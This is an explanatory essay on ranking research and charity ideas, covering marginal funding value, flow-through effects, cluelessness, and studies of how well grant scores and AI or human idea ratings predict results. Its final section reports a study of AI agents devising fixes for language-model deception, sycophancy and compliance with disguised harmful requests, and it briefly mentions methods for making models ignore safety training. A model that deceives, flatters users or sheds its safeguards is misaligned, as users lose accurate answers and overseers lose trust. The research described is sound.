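If a problem is solvable, someone will probably solve it eventually, so an extra dollar mostly makes the solution arrive sooner. Suppose the solution in the earlier example would be worth $50 billion a year. If nobody else would have found it for 30 years, a 0.02% chance of finding it now is worth about $330 million (ignoring discounting), or $33 for each dollar of the $10 million. If another team would have found it two years later, the same chance is worth about $2 per dollar.

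Cotton-Barratt builds this into his model by assuming that other funders' spending grows at a steady rate *f* and doesn't react to the extra dollar. The derivation has three steps:

1. Total spending also grows at rate *f*, so it covers an equal part of the logarithmic scale each year. If there is a probability *p* of success by the time spending reaches *y*, the chance of success in any one year is about *p* × *f* ÷ ln(*y*/*z*).
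2. If the solution arrives in a year when others spend *R*, the extra dollar makes it arrive 1/*R* years earlier. With a benefit of *B* a year, that is worth *B*/*R*.
3. Because *R* grows each year, this gain shrinks at rate *f*. Adding up all the years gives about 1/*f* times the first year's value, and *f* cancels.

The value of an extra dollar is therefore about

*p* × *B* ÷ (*R* × ln(*y*/*z*))

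where *R* is now current annual spending. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt guessed that the world spends $5 billion a year, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. This gives 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ (5 × 4.6), or about $22 of benefit for every dollar. He took it as a reason to do a more careful calculation. Max Dalton used the same approach for vaccines and treatments for neglected diseases. As Cotton-Barratt summarises the results, well-targeted research of this kind could be more cost-effective than the best direct health programmes open to donors.

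The only funder in a field chooses instead between spending a dollar now and investing it for a year first. Spending now is better until total spending reaches *k* × *B* ÷ *i*, where *B* is the annual benefit of a solution, *i* is the interest rate, and *k* is *p* ÷ ln(*y*/*z*), with *p* the chance of success as total spending grows from *z* to *y*. At 3% interest, with a 50% chance of success by the time spending has grown a thousandfold, the funder should keep spending until the total is about twice the annual benefit.

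Cotton-Barratt expected his assumptions to introduce an error of perhaps a factor of two or three in most cases. That seems a little optimistic, since the $22 for fusion would fall to about $5 if the difficulty were spread evenly over dollars. That fall is still much smaller than the twentyfold drop in the chance of immediate success, because the extra dollar keeps its value whenever the solution arrives. The behaviour of other funders may be a larger source of error. An early grant could attract more money to the field or lead others to leave the problem to the first funder.

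The model also assumes that delaying a solution only loses the benefits it would have produced in the meantime. This is false when there is a deadline, as with a vaccine that has to be ready before a pandemic. The University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2015) argued that people who don't know the deadline should give extra weight to the possibility that it is early, because less work will have been done by then. Suppose total spending would reach $100 million by an early deadline and $1 billion by a late one. Under the logarithmic model, an extra $1 million raises the chance of success about ten times as much if the deadline is early.

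## How to count flow-through effects

Research does most of its good indirectly, by changing what other people do later. Programmes that deliver something directly, such as mosquito nets, also have indirect and later consequences, called flow-through effects. These can change a ranking if they are large and differ between ideas, but the largest ones may be the hardest to predict.

### The effects of a mosquito net

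A funder buys nets mainly to stop young children dying of malaria. The nets could have many other effects, some of them harmful:

| Where the effect falls | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Other people now | Parents spend less on treatment and miss less work | Mosquitoes become resistant to the insecticide, so other people's nets protect them less |
| Growth and institutions | Healthy children earn more as adults, and a larger population may speed up development | A larger population may use up resources or make politics less stable |
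| Research and funding | Surveys after a campaign improve later decisions | Other funders spend less on nets |
| Animals | Richer societies may do more to protect animals | People who live longer and earn more eat more meat from factory farms |
| The far future | A richer world may cope better with catastrophes | Dangerous technologies may arrive sooner |

GiveWell's models of net grants already count some of these, such as higher earnings in adulthood and the response of other funders.

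Other effects are uncertain even in direction. Saving children's lives could increase or reduce the population, because parents may have fewer children if they expect more of them to survive. In *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), a transcript of a phone discussion between Holden Karnofsky and four others, one participant said that some people in the field think this response is strong enough for malaria control to reduce the population. Karnofsky said GiveWell had done a lot of work on the question but found the studies "really problematic". Even if researchers settled the question, funders would still disagree about whether a larger population is better.

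### Five ways to handle them

One option is to leave flow-through effects out, which is reasonable if they are roughly proportional to direct benefits, because multiplying every idea's value by the same number does not change the order. The philosopher Nick Beckstead defended this assumption in a comment on Karnofsky's May 2013 GiveWell post, *Flow-through effects*. He expected that, other things being equal, solving a problem with ten times the direct benefit would also have ten times the flow-through effects. GiveWell mostly left long-run effects out of its work at the time, although Karnofsky's reason was that he doubted anyone could estimate them well. A commenter on *Are GiveWell Top Charities Too Speculative?* disputed the proportionality assumption, seeing no reason why GiveDirectly and the Against Malaria Foundation should affect the economy in proportion to their short-term impact.

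Researchers who use a scoring table can add a column for flow-through effects. Charity Entrepreneurship included these effects in its "externalities" criterion in 2019/20, and Nonlinear, which ranked ideas for AI safety projects, planned a column for them.

The quickest way to count flow-through effects in an explicit model is to adjust the direct benefit by a percentage. Beckstead proposed multiplying it by a "flow-through ratio", which would be higher for programmes that help people who are well placed to help others. GiveWell makes a similar percentage adjustment for smaller benefits and drawbacks in the Ituri model.

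A more thorough method is to model each effect. For example, GiveWell estimated how much GiveDirectly's transfers raise the consumption of people who do not receive them.

Alternatively, a funder can ignore flow-through effects unless they give a reason to reject an idea. In 2020, for example, Charity Entrepreneurship worried that government money for research might come out of aid budgets. Karnofsky doubted in 2013 that such reasoning would often be strong enough to rule anything out. The one case he could recall was GiveWell's decision to give much lower priority to direct aid in rich countries.

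### How the method changes the order

In this invented example, the funder compares nets with adding iron to flour, which prevents fewer deaths but makes more people productive. The figures are units of good per $1,000.

| | Nets | Iron in flour |
|---|---|---|
| Direct health benefit | 100 | 80 |
| Higher earnings later in life | +20 | +50 |
| Effects on the wider economy | +15 | +20 |
| Effects on farmed animals | −15 | −10 |
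| Total | 120 | 140 |

If the scoring table gives one point for every 10 units, nets score 10 for direct benefit and 2 for flow-through effects, and iron scores 8 and 6.

| Treatment | Nets | Iron in flour | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave flow-through effects out | 100 | 80 | Nets |
| Column with 20% of the weight | 8.4 | 7.6 | Nets |
| Column with 50% of the weight | 6.0 | 7.0 | Iron |
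| Add 30% to both | 130 | 104 | Nets |
| Add 20% to nets and 75% to iron | 120 | 140 | Iron |
| Model every effect | 120 | 140 | Iron |
| Reject an idea if its harm to animals exceeds its direct benefit | 100 | 80 | Nets |

Iron ranks first if the flow-through column gets more than a third of the weight. A point represents 10 units in both columns, so equal weights would match the full model. A 20% weight for flow-through effects counts each unit of flow-through good a quarter as much as a unit of direct good.

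That discount may be sensible if the flow-through estimates are much less reliable than the trial results behind the direct benefit. A funder who expects most flow-through effects to be close to zero should shrink the estimates toward zero. In this example, iron ranks first only if the funder keeps more than half of each estimate.

Using flow-through effects only to reject ideas changes the order if the funder cares more about animals. With seven times the weight on animals, nets do 105 units of harm to them and iron does 70. The rule then rejects nets, because 105 is more than 100, and keeps iron. But nets would still do 30 units of good overall after counting their benefits to earnings and the economy, which the rule leaves out. A funder who looks only for harmful side effects will reject some ideas that are good on balance.

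Double counting can also change the ranking. Suppose the figure of 80 for iron comes from a study that measured both health and income, and 30 of those units are higher earnings. Adding 50 for earnings then counts the 30 twice. The correct total for iron is 110, below the 120 for nets. The same mistake can happen in a scoring table if researchers base the direct score on a cost-effectiveness estimate that already includes earnings. It can also happen between ideas, if researchers credit a training programme with its graduates' later work in one model and credit the graduates' employer with the same work in another.

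### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky's post gave reasons to expect flow-through effects to be good on average. By almost every measure, life has improved since the Industrial Revolution and is better in rich countries than in poor ones. Many of the harms people feared from new technology did not last. For example, American emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, rose sharply in the mid-20th century but later fell to much lower levels. Karnofsky thought people who become healthier, richer and better informed can solve problems they would otherwise have had to ignore.

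On Karnofsky's view, a child who avoids malaria may grow up to help others, who go on to help more people. He thought it conceivable that these indirect benefits "swamp" the direct ones, and took this as another reason not to follow cost-effectiveness estimates literally. It also meant, he thought, that donors should not automatically fund work on the problem they consider most important. Someone who cared only about women's education could conceivably do best by buying malaria nets, if the opportunities to fund nets were much better.

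Beckstead questioned this last step, because flow-through effects give no reason to favour a smaller problem if they are proportional to direct benefits. Karnofsky replied with an example in which a donor must choose between a 10% chance of solving problem X, which would save 1,000 lives, and a 0.1% chance of solving problem Y, which would save a million. If only direct effects count, Y is ten times better, with 1,000 expected lives saved compared with 100 for X.

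Now suppose that each person saved has a 1% chance of working on whichever problem remains, with the same odds of success as the donor. If the donor solves X, the 1,000 people saved have a combined chance of about 1% of solving Y, which adds 10,000 lives in expectation. X is then worth 0.1 × (1,000 + 10,000) = 1,100 lives. Karnofsky wrote that X would be about ten times better than Y, but by his numbers it would be only about 10% better.

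Beckstead pointed out that the example depends on there being only two problems. The million people saved by solving Y could solve X 1,000 times over, but they have nothing else to work on, so almost all their help is wasted. He later thought the example might apply where success is all-or-nothing and would change the world. Karnofsky agreed that it was limited to such cases, but he still thought people often do more good by working on the problem they are best placed to solve.

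Toby Ord, also commenting on the post, agreed that indirect effects could exceed direct ones but doubted that Karnofsky had shown it. He argued that the link between wealth and well-being does not prove that one causes the other. Extra income also helps people less as they get richer, so growth could do much less good than a health programme. He added that trying to raise growth in poor countries was the main failure in the history of aid, while efforts to improve health had succeeded. Karnofsky considered the evidence on growth inconclusive, because countries with more obstacles to growth attract more aid. He said his post showed only that comparisons between causes were less clear than they seemed.

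### Christiano's case for studying long-run effects

In the phone discussion three months later, Paul Christiano, then a graduate student, argued that people understood very little about the long-run effects of reducing poverty, raising growth or speeding up technology. Because these effects could determine which causes deserve support, he thought people should study them far more. Another participant suggested that GiveWell should ask how lower infant mortality would change a country over 50, 100 or 1,000 years, instead of refining its estimate of how much nets reduce infant mortality per dollar.

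Karnofsky agreed that these questions were very important but expected to learn little from each hour spent on them. He would not drop a promising cause because a rough calculation about the distant future favoured another. He therefore wanted to leave such analysis until last, after finding out what philanthropists could do in each field and who was already doing it. Another participant favoured doing both at once, since knowing which areas of science matter most would help a funder decide which areas to learn to influence.

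Someone on the call argued that better treatment of farmed animals would have smaller long-run effects than bed nets, because it does not make any important group of people more capable. Karnofsky thought this was probably right but would not rule the cause out, because many of the achievements that most improved humanity's prospects came from people who were just trying to do something useful and did it very well. He suspected that an excellent project on factory farming might also have good effects that nobody could yet identify.

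In *What proxies to use for flow-through effects?* (2013), Carl Shulman, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed which measures to use for these effects. Spending on medical research grows with total economic output, happiness grows more slowly than income, and peace seems to depend more on income per person than on total output. A programme that saves lives may raise the population more than the average income, while one that provides vitamins and minerals may do the reverse. Shulman warned that deliberately raising one measure may break its usual link with the others. For example, if richer countries are more peaceful because of their courts and schools, raising incomes alone may not bring peace.

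### Whether the far future dominates

Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), argued that the most important effect of our actions, in expectation, is on the path humanity takes over millions of years or longer, because so many people could live in the future. A one-in-a-billion chance of doing one unit of good for each of 10 trillion future people is worth 10,000 units, or 100 times the direct benefit of nets in the earlier example. On this view, a ranking based on direct benefits leaves out most of what matters.

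The thesis distinguishes between speeding up development and changing its direction. Christiano made a similar distinction when he argued that general progress is not the best way to help the far future. Growth must eventually slow down, so faster growth today will make little difference to people living long after that. Faster growth also brings forward both the problems that progress creates and the means to solve them. If the world of 1900 had arrived in 1800, people in the nineteenth century would have lived better, but later history might have been much the same, 100 years earlier. Christiano concluded that which kinds of progress come first matters more than how fast progress happens overall. His argument weakens the case that nets help the far future by speeding up development, but not the case that they do good over the next century.

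In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord imagines all kinds of progress arriving a year early. If humanity still ends on the same date, it loses a year at today's standard of living and gains a year at the highest standard it ever reaches. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity loses the year at today's standard and gains nothing. The same advance in progress can therefore be very good or slightly bad, depending on what eventually ends humanity.

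People also disagree about what large flow-through effects would do to rankings. Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, argued that they shrink the apparently huge gaps between charities. If one charity does 100 units of direct good and another does 1, and each also has 50 units of flow-through effects, the ratio falls from 100 to about 3. *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014) is a reply defending the possibility of large gaps. Tomasik's conclusion depends on flow-through effects being similar across charities. If one charity is much more likely than another to affect the far future, counting that effect will widen the gap. GiveWell later argued that even a donor who prioritizes the far future has good reason to consider better-understood work with nearer-term results, partly for its flow-through effects.

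### Why unknown effects may not cancel

Funders often treat unpredictable effects as if they cancel out, which is plausible for some of them. Driving to the shops could delay a stranger by a few seconds and change which child they conceive, and so change history, but staying at home is just as likely to change it for the better. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that many important choices are different, because there are specific reasons to expect large effects in each direction and no good way to weigh them. For example, bed nets might increase the population, which might speed up technological progress or exhaust resources, and there is no guarantee that these effects are equally strong.

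Philosophers call someone clueless when they cannot tell which of two options is better, which is different from judging the options equal. If two options were exactly equal, adding $10 to one would make it better. But someone who cannot tell whether bed nets help or harm the far future would be no more certain if each net cost slightly less.

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, working paper 2019, published 2021) uses this problem to challenge the priority rankings of effective altruists. One of its examples compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) assigns illustrative values to this choice: 10 for saving a child from malaria, 1 for granting a wish, and, for the future, −100 if humanity uses up its resources and 50 if it does not.

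The chance of using up resources is 30% if the donor pays for a wish. If the donor buys nets, it could be anything from 30% to 80%, and the donor has no good reason to pick one number in that range. The expected values are:

- Wish: 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6
- Nets, at 30%: 10 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 15
- Nets, at 80%: 10 + 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 50 = −60

Nets are better only if the chance is below 36%, so a rise of six percentage points would cancel their advantage. Under the maximality rule, which Mogensen considers plausible for such cases, an option is acceptable unless another is better at every probability in the range. Both donations are therefore acceptable, although nets do ten times as much direct good.

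Ordinary expected value would give the donor a clear answer, but a different arbitrary guess could reverse it. A defender of the method can reply that the donor should settle on a best guess, such as 55%, and act on it. The expected value of nets would then be −22.5, which would favour the wish by a wide margin. But the donor has no better reason to choose 55% than 32%, which would favour nets.

### Replies to cluelessness

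One reply is to choose work that aims directly at the far future, where the direction of the effect may be clearer. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce risks from AI saves only 0.001 lives per $100. They are more confident that no reasonable person would have that figure as a single best guess. Kollin and colleagues think the reply is overconfident, partly because attempts to prevent catastrophes can backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research on new pathogens might help someone build a biological weapon. People also know there are possibilities they have not thought of, which makes precise estimates even harder to defend.

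*The Case for Longtermism* treats the difficulty of influencing the very distant future as the most serious objection to longtermism, the view that far-future effects matter most. The philosopher Christian Tarsney asked whether the size of the future grows faster than our ability to predictably affect it shrinks. In the simplest form of his approach, an action makes the world better by *b* units a year, but each year an unrelated event has a probability *r* of wiping out the difference. The total expected benefit is then about *b* ÷ *r*. If *r* is 1%, the action is worth 100 years of benefit, and if *r* is 0.1%, 1,000 years.

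The result is much more sensitive to *r* if civilisation spreads through space. If it expands at a steady speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. If the benefit in year *t* is *b* × *t*³, the total is about 6*b* ÷ *r*⁴, so a tenfold fall in *r* makes the action 10,000 times as valuable. Tarsney found that far-future work often has the higher expected value, but that on some views of the world this depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. A funder who ignores such probabilities would reach a different conclusion. The model also assumes that the action initially pushes the world in a good direction, but Mogensen's donor does not know whether it does.

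Another reply is that the evidence settles only some choices. Herlitz (2019) argues in *Cluelessness and rational choice* that effective altruists should accept that their views only partly determine what they ought to do, rather than become sceptics. A ranking could then rule out clearly bad ideas and leave the funder to choose among the rest on other grounds.

### Bracketing

Kollin and colleagues try to justify the common intuition that the donor should buy nets. They propose "bracketing", which means setting aside the effects the donor is clueless about and deciding on the rest. In the example, the donor ignores the future and compares 10 for nets with 1 for the wish. Bracketing differs from ignoring all distant effects because it would keep a distant effect that was predictable and set aside a near-term effect the donor was clueless about.

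Bracketing has two versions. In bottom-up bracketing, the donor considers each person separately and sets aside anyone for whom the better option is unclear. This can lead to a choice that is worse whatever happens, as in the following case, where the donor has no idea how likely an event is.

| | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Ann 1, Ben 10, Cat 0 | Ann 1, Ben 0, Cat 10 |
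| Option B | Ann 0, Ben 0, Cat 20 | Ann 0, Ben 20, Cat 0 |

Whether or not the event happens, B gives a total of 20 and A gives 11. But Ben does better under A if the event happens and under B if it does not, and for Cat it is the other way round. The donor therefore sets Ben and Cat aside and chooses A on the basis of Ann alone.

Top-down bracketing avoids this by looking for the largest groups for which the donor can tell which option is better. Here the largest such group is all three people, so the donor chooses B. Kollin and colleagues prefer this version. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous competition entry, defends the bottom-up version on the grounds that it centres on individual people.

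Top-down bracketing does not always give an answer. If a funder is sure that nets help children and harm farmed animals, but cannot tell which effect is larger, the children and the animals form separate groups that favour opposite choices. Both versions of bracketing can also rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Someone who followed such a ranking through a series of trades could end up with something worse than they started with. Kollin and colleagues add a rule that excludes plans with this result, but they are not confident that it is the best solution.

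Bracketing tends to favour programmes with near-term benefits, since people are usually more clueless about the distant future. But it does not justify leaving out all flow-through effects. In the earlier example, a funder who could predict earnings but was clueless about the wider economy and farmed animals would still rank iron above nets, by 130 to 120.

The debate is still open. DiGiovanni, who co-wrote the bracketing paper, has argued separately that evidence about the future is too poor to show which actions are better overall. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, which invited replies to his argument, said that nobody had yet published a definitive one.

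Bracketing may also fail to recommend a study that seems clearly worth doing, as Kollin and colleagues acknowledge. Such a study could reveal the direction of an effect that a funder now sets aside, and so change which option is best.

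## Do rankings predict which ideas succeed?

A researcher can check a ranking by recording it and then seeing whether the higher-ranked ideas did better once people carried them out. But people rarely carry out the lowest-ranked ideas, so nearly all the evidence comes from ideas that ranked well. Most of it is about medical research grants.

### Grant scores and later results

At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, panels of scientists score each application. The NIH converts the scores to percentiles, where 0 is best, and mostly funds applications in that order until the money runs out.

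A 2015 analysis compared the percentile ranks that review panels gave 137,215 projects funded between 1980 and 2008 with the projects' later output. Among projects in the same field and year whose leaders had similar track records, those ranked about ten percentile points worse had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%. The panels had therefore learned something from the proposals that the applicants' track records did not show.

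Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a less favourable conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 projects with a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, percentiles explained about 1% of the variation in citations. When one project is drawn randomly from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited project has the better percentile only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 projects with a perfect percentile of 0, 17% produced no citations at all.

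These results are compatible. In the narrower group, each extra percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, so a ten-point gap meant 96 fewer, about a third of the 291 that the average project in the full dataset received. Part of the difference in citations arises because newer projects had better percentiles and papers now attract more citations, which the 15% figure allows for. An agency that funds thousands of projects would benefit from even a modest average difference. But projects with the same percentile vary so much that the percentile hardly helps a funder choose between two good proposals.

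NIH staff sometimes overrule the ranking. About 1% of the funded projects had percentiles worse than 50, and among these, those with worse percentiles tended to receive more citations. This gives some support for letting informed people make exceptions, but it comes from a small group of projects.

### How funding only the top scorers hides the relation

The correlation between scores and results can be lower among funded projects than among all applications. Suppose scores and results are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5 across all applications. If an agency funds only the top-scoring fifth, the correlation among funded projects will be about 0.26, because their scores are similar while the other causes of success vary almost as much as they do among all applications.

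Fang and colleagues found that scores explained 1% of the variation in results, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 among the top fifth of applications. Running the same calculation backwards gives a correlation of about 0.19 among all applications. Funding only the top scorers therefore cuts the observed correlation by about half, but the full correlation would still be weak. This estimate assumes that scores predict results equally well above and below the cut, and nobody can check that without funding some of the rejected applications.

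Reviewers seem better at spotting weak applications than at ranking strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* compares pairs of reviewers who judged the same application against a hypothetical funding threshold. The pairs agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Fang and colleagues propose that reviewers only identify the best 20% of applications. The NIH could then choose among these by lottery or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for one of its grant programmes.

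An agency that uses a lottery gives up whatever small gain the scores offer. But if it also recorded scores, it could find out how well they predict results within the top group. To learn about the rest, it would have to fund a random sample of the applications it would normally reject. Spending 5% of the budget on this sample would lose the agency at most 5% of its usual results, and would let it compare the sample with the top group.

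### How much reviewers agree

A score cannot predict much if it depends mainly on who gave it. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They found no agreement among the reviewers about the applications' quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer scored consistently, but reviewers differed in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score.

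This was a hard test for the reviewers because the NIH had funded all the applications, some immediately and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. But agreement was also low in another experiment, in which 412 scientists judged 48 proposals, half of which had failed to win funding.

Discussion made grant reviewers look more reliable than they were. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels, so a different panel would have ranked the applications differently.

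Reviewers at other funders have agreed with each other more. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.37 for average ratings at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among reviewers for a European fellowship scheme.

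Reliability limits prediction because a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. An average rating with a reliability of 0.18 can correlate at most 0.42 with a project's true merit, and one with a reliability of 0.55 at most 0.74. More reviewers per proposal would raise the limit, but choosing different reviewers may not help much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. They studied factors including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, and most of the effects they found were small.

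### Rating ideas before and after the work

Grant studies follow whole projects, so they cannot separate the effect of the idea from the effect of the laboratory. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, came closer to separating the two by giving researchers ideas that were not their own. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from a topic the researcher had chosen. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models.

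The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the papers. Other reviewers had scored the ideas before anyone tried them.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
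| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored clearly higher beforehand but lower afterwards, although the final difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. A funder who picked the ideas rated highest beforehand would have chosen mostly AI ideas, without getting better results.

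The correlations within each group are more worrying for someone ranking ideas. The correlation between overall scores before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. AI ideas that had seemed more exciting tended to have less exciting results (a correlation of −0.32). But the groups are very small. With 19 human ideas, the data are consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The final scores are also reviewers' opinions, so they have the same problems of reviewer agreement as grant scores.

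The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before the ideas were carried out, many reviewers assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting that would be. Afterwards, they could see the results, and they also noticed that comparisons were missing and that the methods needed a lot of computing. Six of the AI ideas called for studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring, but leaving out those ideas did not change the conclusion.

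Selection may have contributed too. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that, in the earlier study that supplied the ideas, the AI system chose from many candidates while each human expert contributed one idea. If the system favoured ideas that merely sounded good, and the same features impressed the reviewers, the optimizer's curse would tend to produce a larger fall for the AI ideas.

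*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026), a later study, tests ideas without carrying them out, by comparing them with papers that other people go on to publish. Jiang had AI systems propose ideas using only literature from before a cutoff date, matched the ideas to papers from the following 30 months, and scored them by those papers' citation counts and publication venues. Ideas that a language model had judged more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). An original idea that nobody else had would match no paper and score badly, which weakens this result as evidence against novelty. The measure also gives high scores to ideas that others would have pursued anyway, even though proposing those ideas adds little.

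Judging finished work is easier than judging ideas. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), human reviewers' scores for completed AI papers had a correlation of 0.57 with later citations, compared with 0.38 for the best automated method. For four automated methods, the correlation came from separating likely acceptances from likely rejections, not from ranking the accepted papers. Fang and colleagues found the same weakness in grant review.

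### Predicting which of two ideas works better

Comparing two ideas on a measurable result is less vague than rating them. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training. The task was to predict which idea in each pair had done better on most of the tests in the conference paper.

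Researchers trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of research ideas and let it search older papers. The system judged about 77% of 1,585 new pairs correctly, while models without this training did no better than guessing. On a harder set of 45 pairs, it scored 64.4%, while groups of five experts, deciding by majority vote, scored 48.9%, no better than guessing. The difference was only seven pairs (29 against 22), and the experts might do better with more time, since they spent about nine minutes on each judgement.

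Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 unpublished comparisons from Si and colleagues' project. It got 21 right (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. This test is small but important because the larger one used only published papers. Many failed ideas never reach a conference, so a system can learn to tell successful methods from the weaker ones in the same papers without learning to recognise ideas that will fail.

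Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, took 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and trained a model much smaller than GPT-5 on most of them. The model correctly predicted which idea scored higher in 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The ideas in the main test came from the same years as the training ideas, which makes prediction easier than it would be for new research. The model also did well on a separate set from 2024 onwards and on Wen and colleagues' pairs. All these tests measure how well a model predicts which method scores higher, so a funder would still have to judge whether a higher score matters.

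### Charities and philanthropic grants

There is less evidence about interventions. Charity Entrepreneurship's process has launched more than 50 charities, about a quarter of which close within two years. This closure rate does not show whether the process picks good ideas, because a charity can survive without doing much good. The rate also depends on the founders and their training as well as the quality of the idea. A fair test would give similar founders and funding to some ideas that the process rejected.

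Comparing the launched charities' original scores with their results would not settle the question either. If scores and results had a correlation of 0.5 across the long list of ideas, the correlation among the top 1% would be only about 0.18. With 50 charities, researchers need a correlation of nearly 0.3 to confidently distinguish it from zero.

GiveWell publishes reviews of past grants and revises its estimates as evidence arrives. It raised its estimate for New Incentives and lowered its estimate for No Lean Season. GiveWell can learn from these reviews that an estimate was too high or too low, but not whether it ranked its options correctly, because it has no comparable results for the programmes it turned down.

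In 2022 Open Philanthropy checked forecasts that its staff had made about their grants, such as whether a grantee would reach a milestone on time. The forecasts were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the staff had predicted. But the person who made a forecast usually also scored it, and the scored forecasts were not a random sample. Good calibration also doesn't show that someone can rank grants. If 60% of grants succeed, someone who gives every grant a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone choose between grants. Forecasts about milestones also don't measure how much good a grant does, since a grantee can reach every milestone and still achieve little.

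The CHNRI follow-up on newborn health has a similar gap, since it tracked whether researchers took up the top 20 priorities but not whether those priorities were better than the others.

### When testing can replace ranking

If predictions are this weak, a funder may do better to try several ideas and keep the best. In the earlier model of long lists, one funder ranks 100 ideas with a correlation of 0.19, the estimate for the NIH, and picks the top one. That idea is on average 0.19 × 2.51 = 0.48 standard deviations above the mean. Another funder picks ten ideas at random, tests them accurately and keeps the best, which is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The ranking would need a correlation of about 0.61 to do as well.

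Testing every idea is practical only if each test is quick. Si and colleagues' method takes 103 hours per idea, so testing 100 ideas would take about 10,000 hours. A trial of a new charity can take years. *IdeaScientist* (2026) adds that a test's result depends on the skill of whoever carries out the idea as well as the idea's quality. A good idea can therefore fail because of bad code. The usual compromise is to reject weak ideas with a quick ranking and test the rest, so even a modest ability to predict results is useful.

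AI agents can make some tests very cheap. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten ways language models misbehave, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method and tested it on a small model. The agents saw the score, shared it with one another and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

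The agents tested 1,601 methods. Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour it closed. They took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if even one benchmark did not improve. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. For each of the ten failures, the leading method also improved behaviour on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

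For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not test or revise their ideas. A human idea that damaged the model's abilities scored zero, while an agent could see the problem and try something else. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero after this check. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is probably too high, and the 28 researchers may not represent the strongest people in the field.

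Cost made testing attractive here. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the graphics processors. Eight hours of a researcher's time, at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, cost $1,200 and produced one untested idea.

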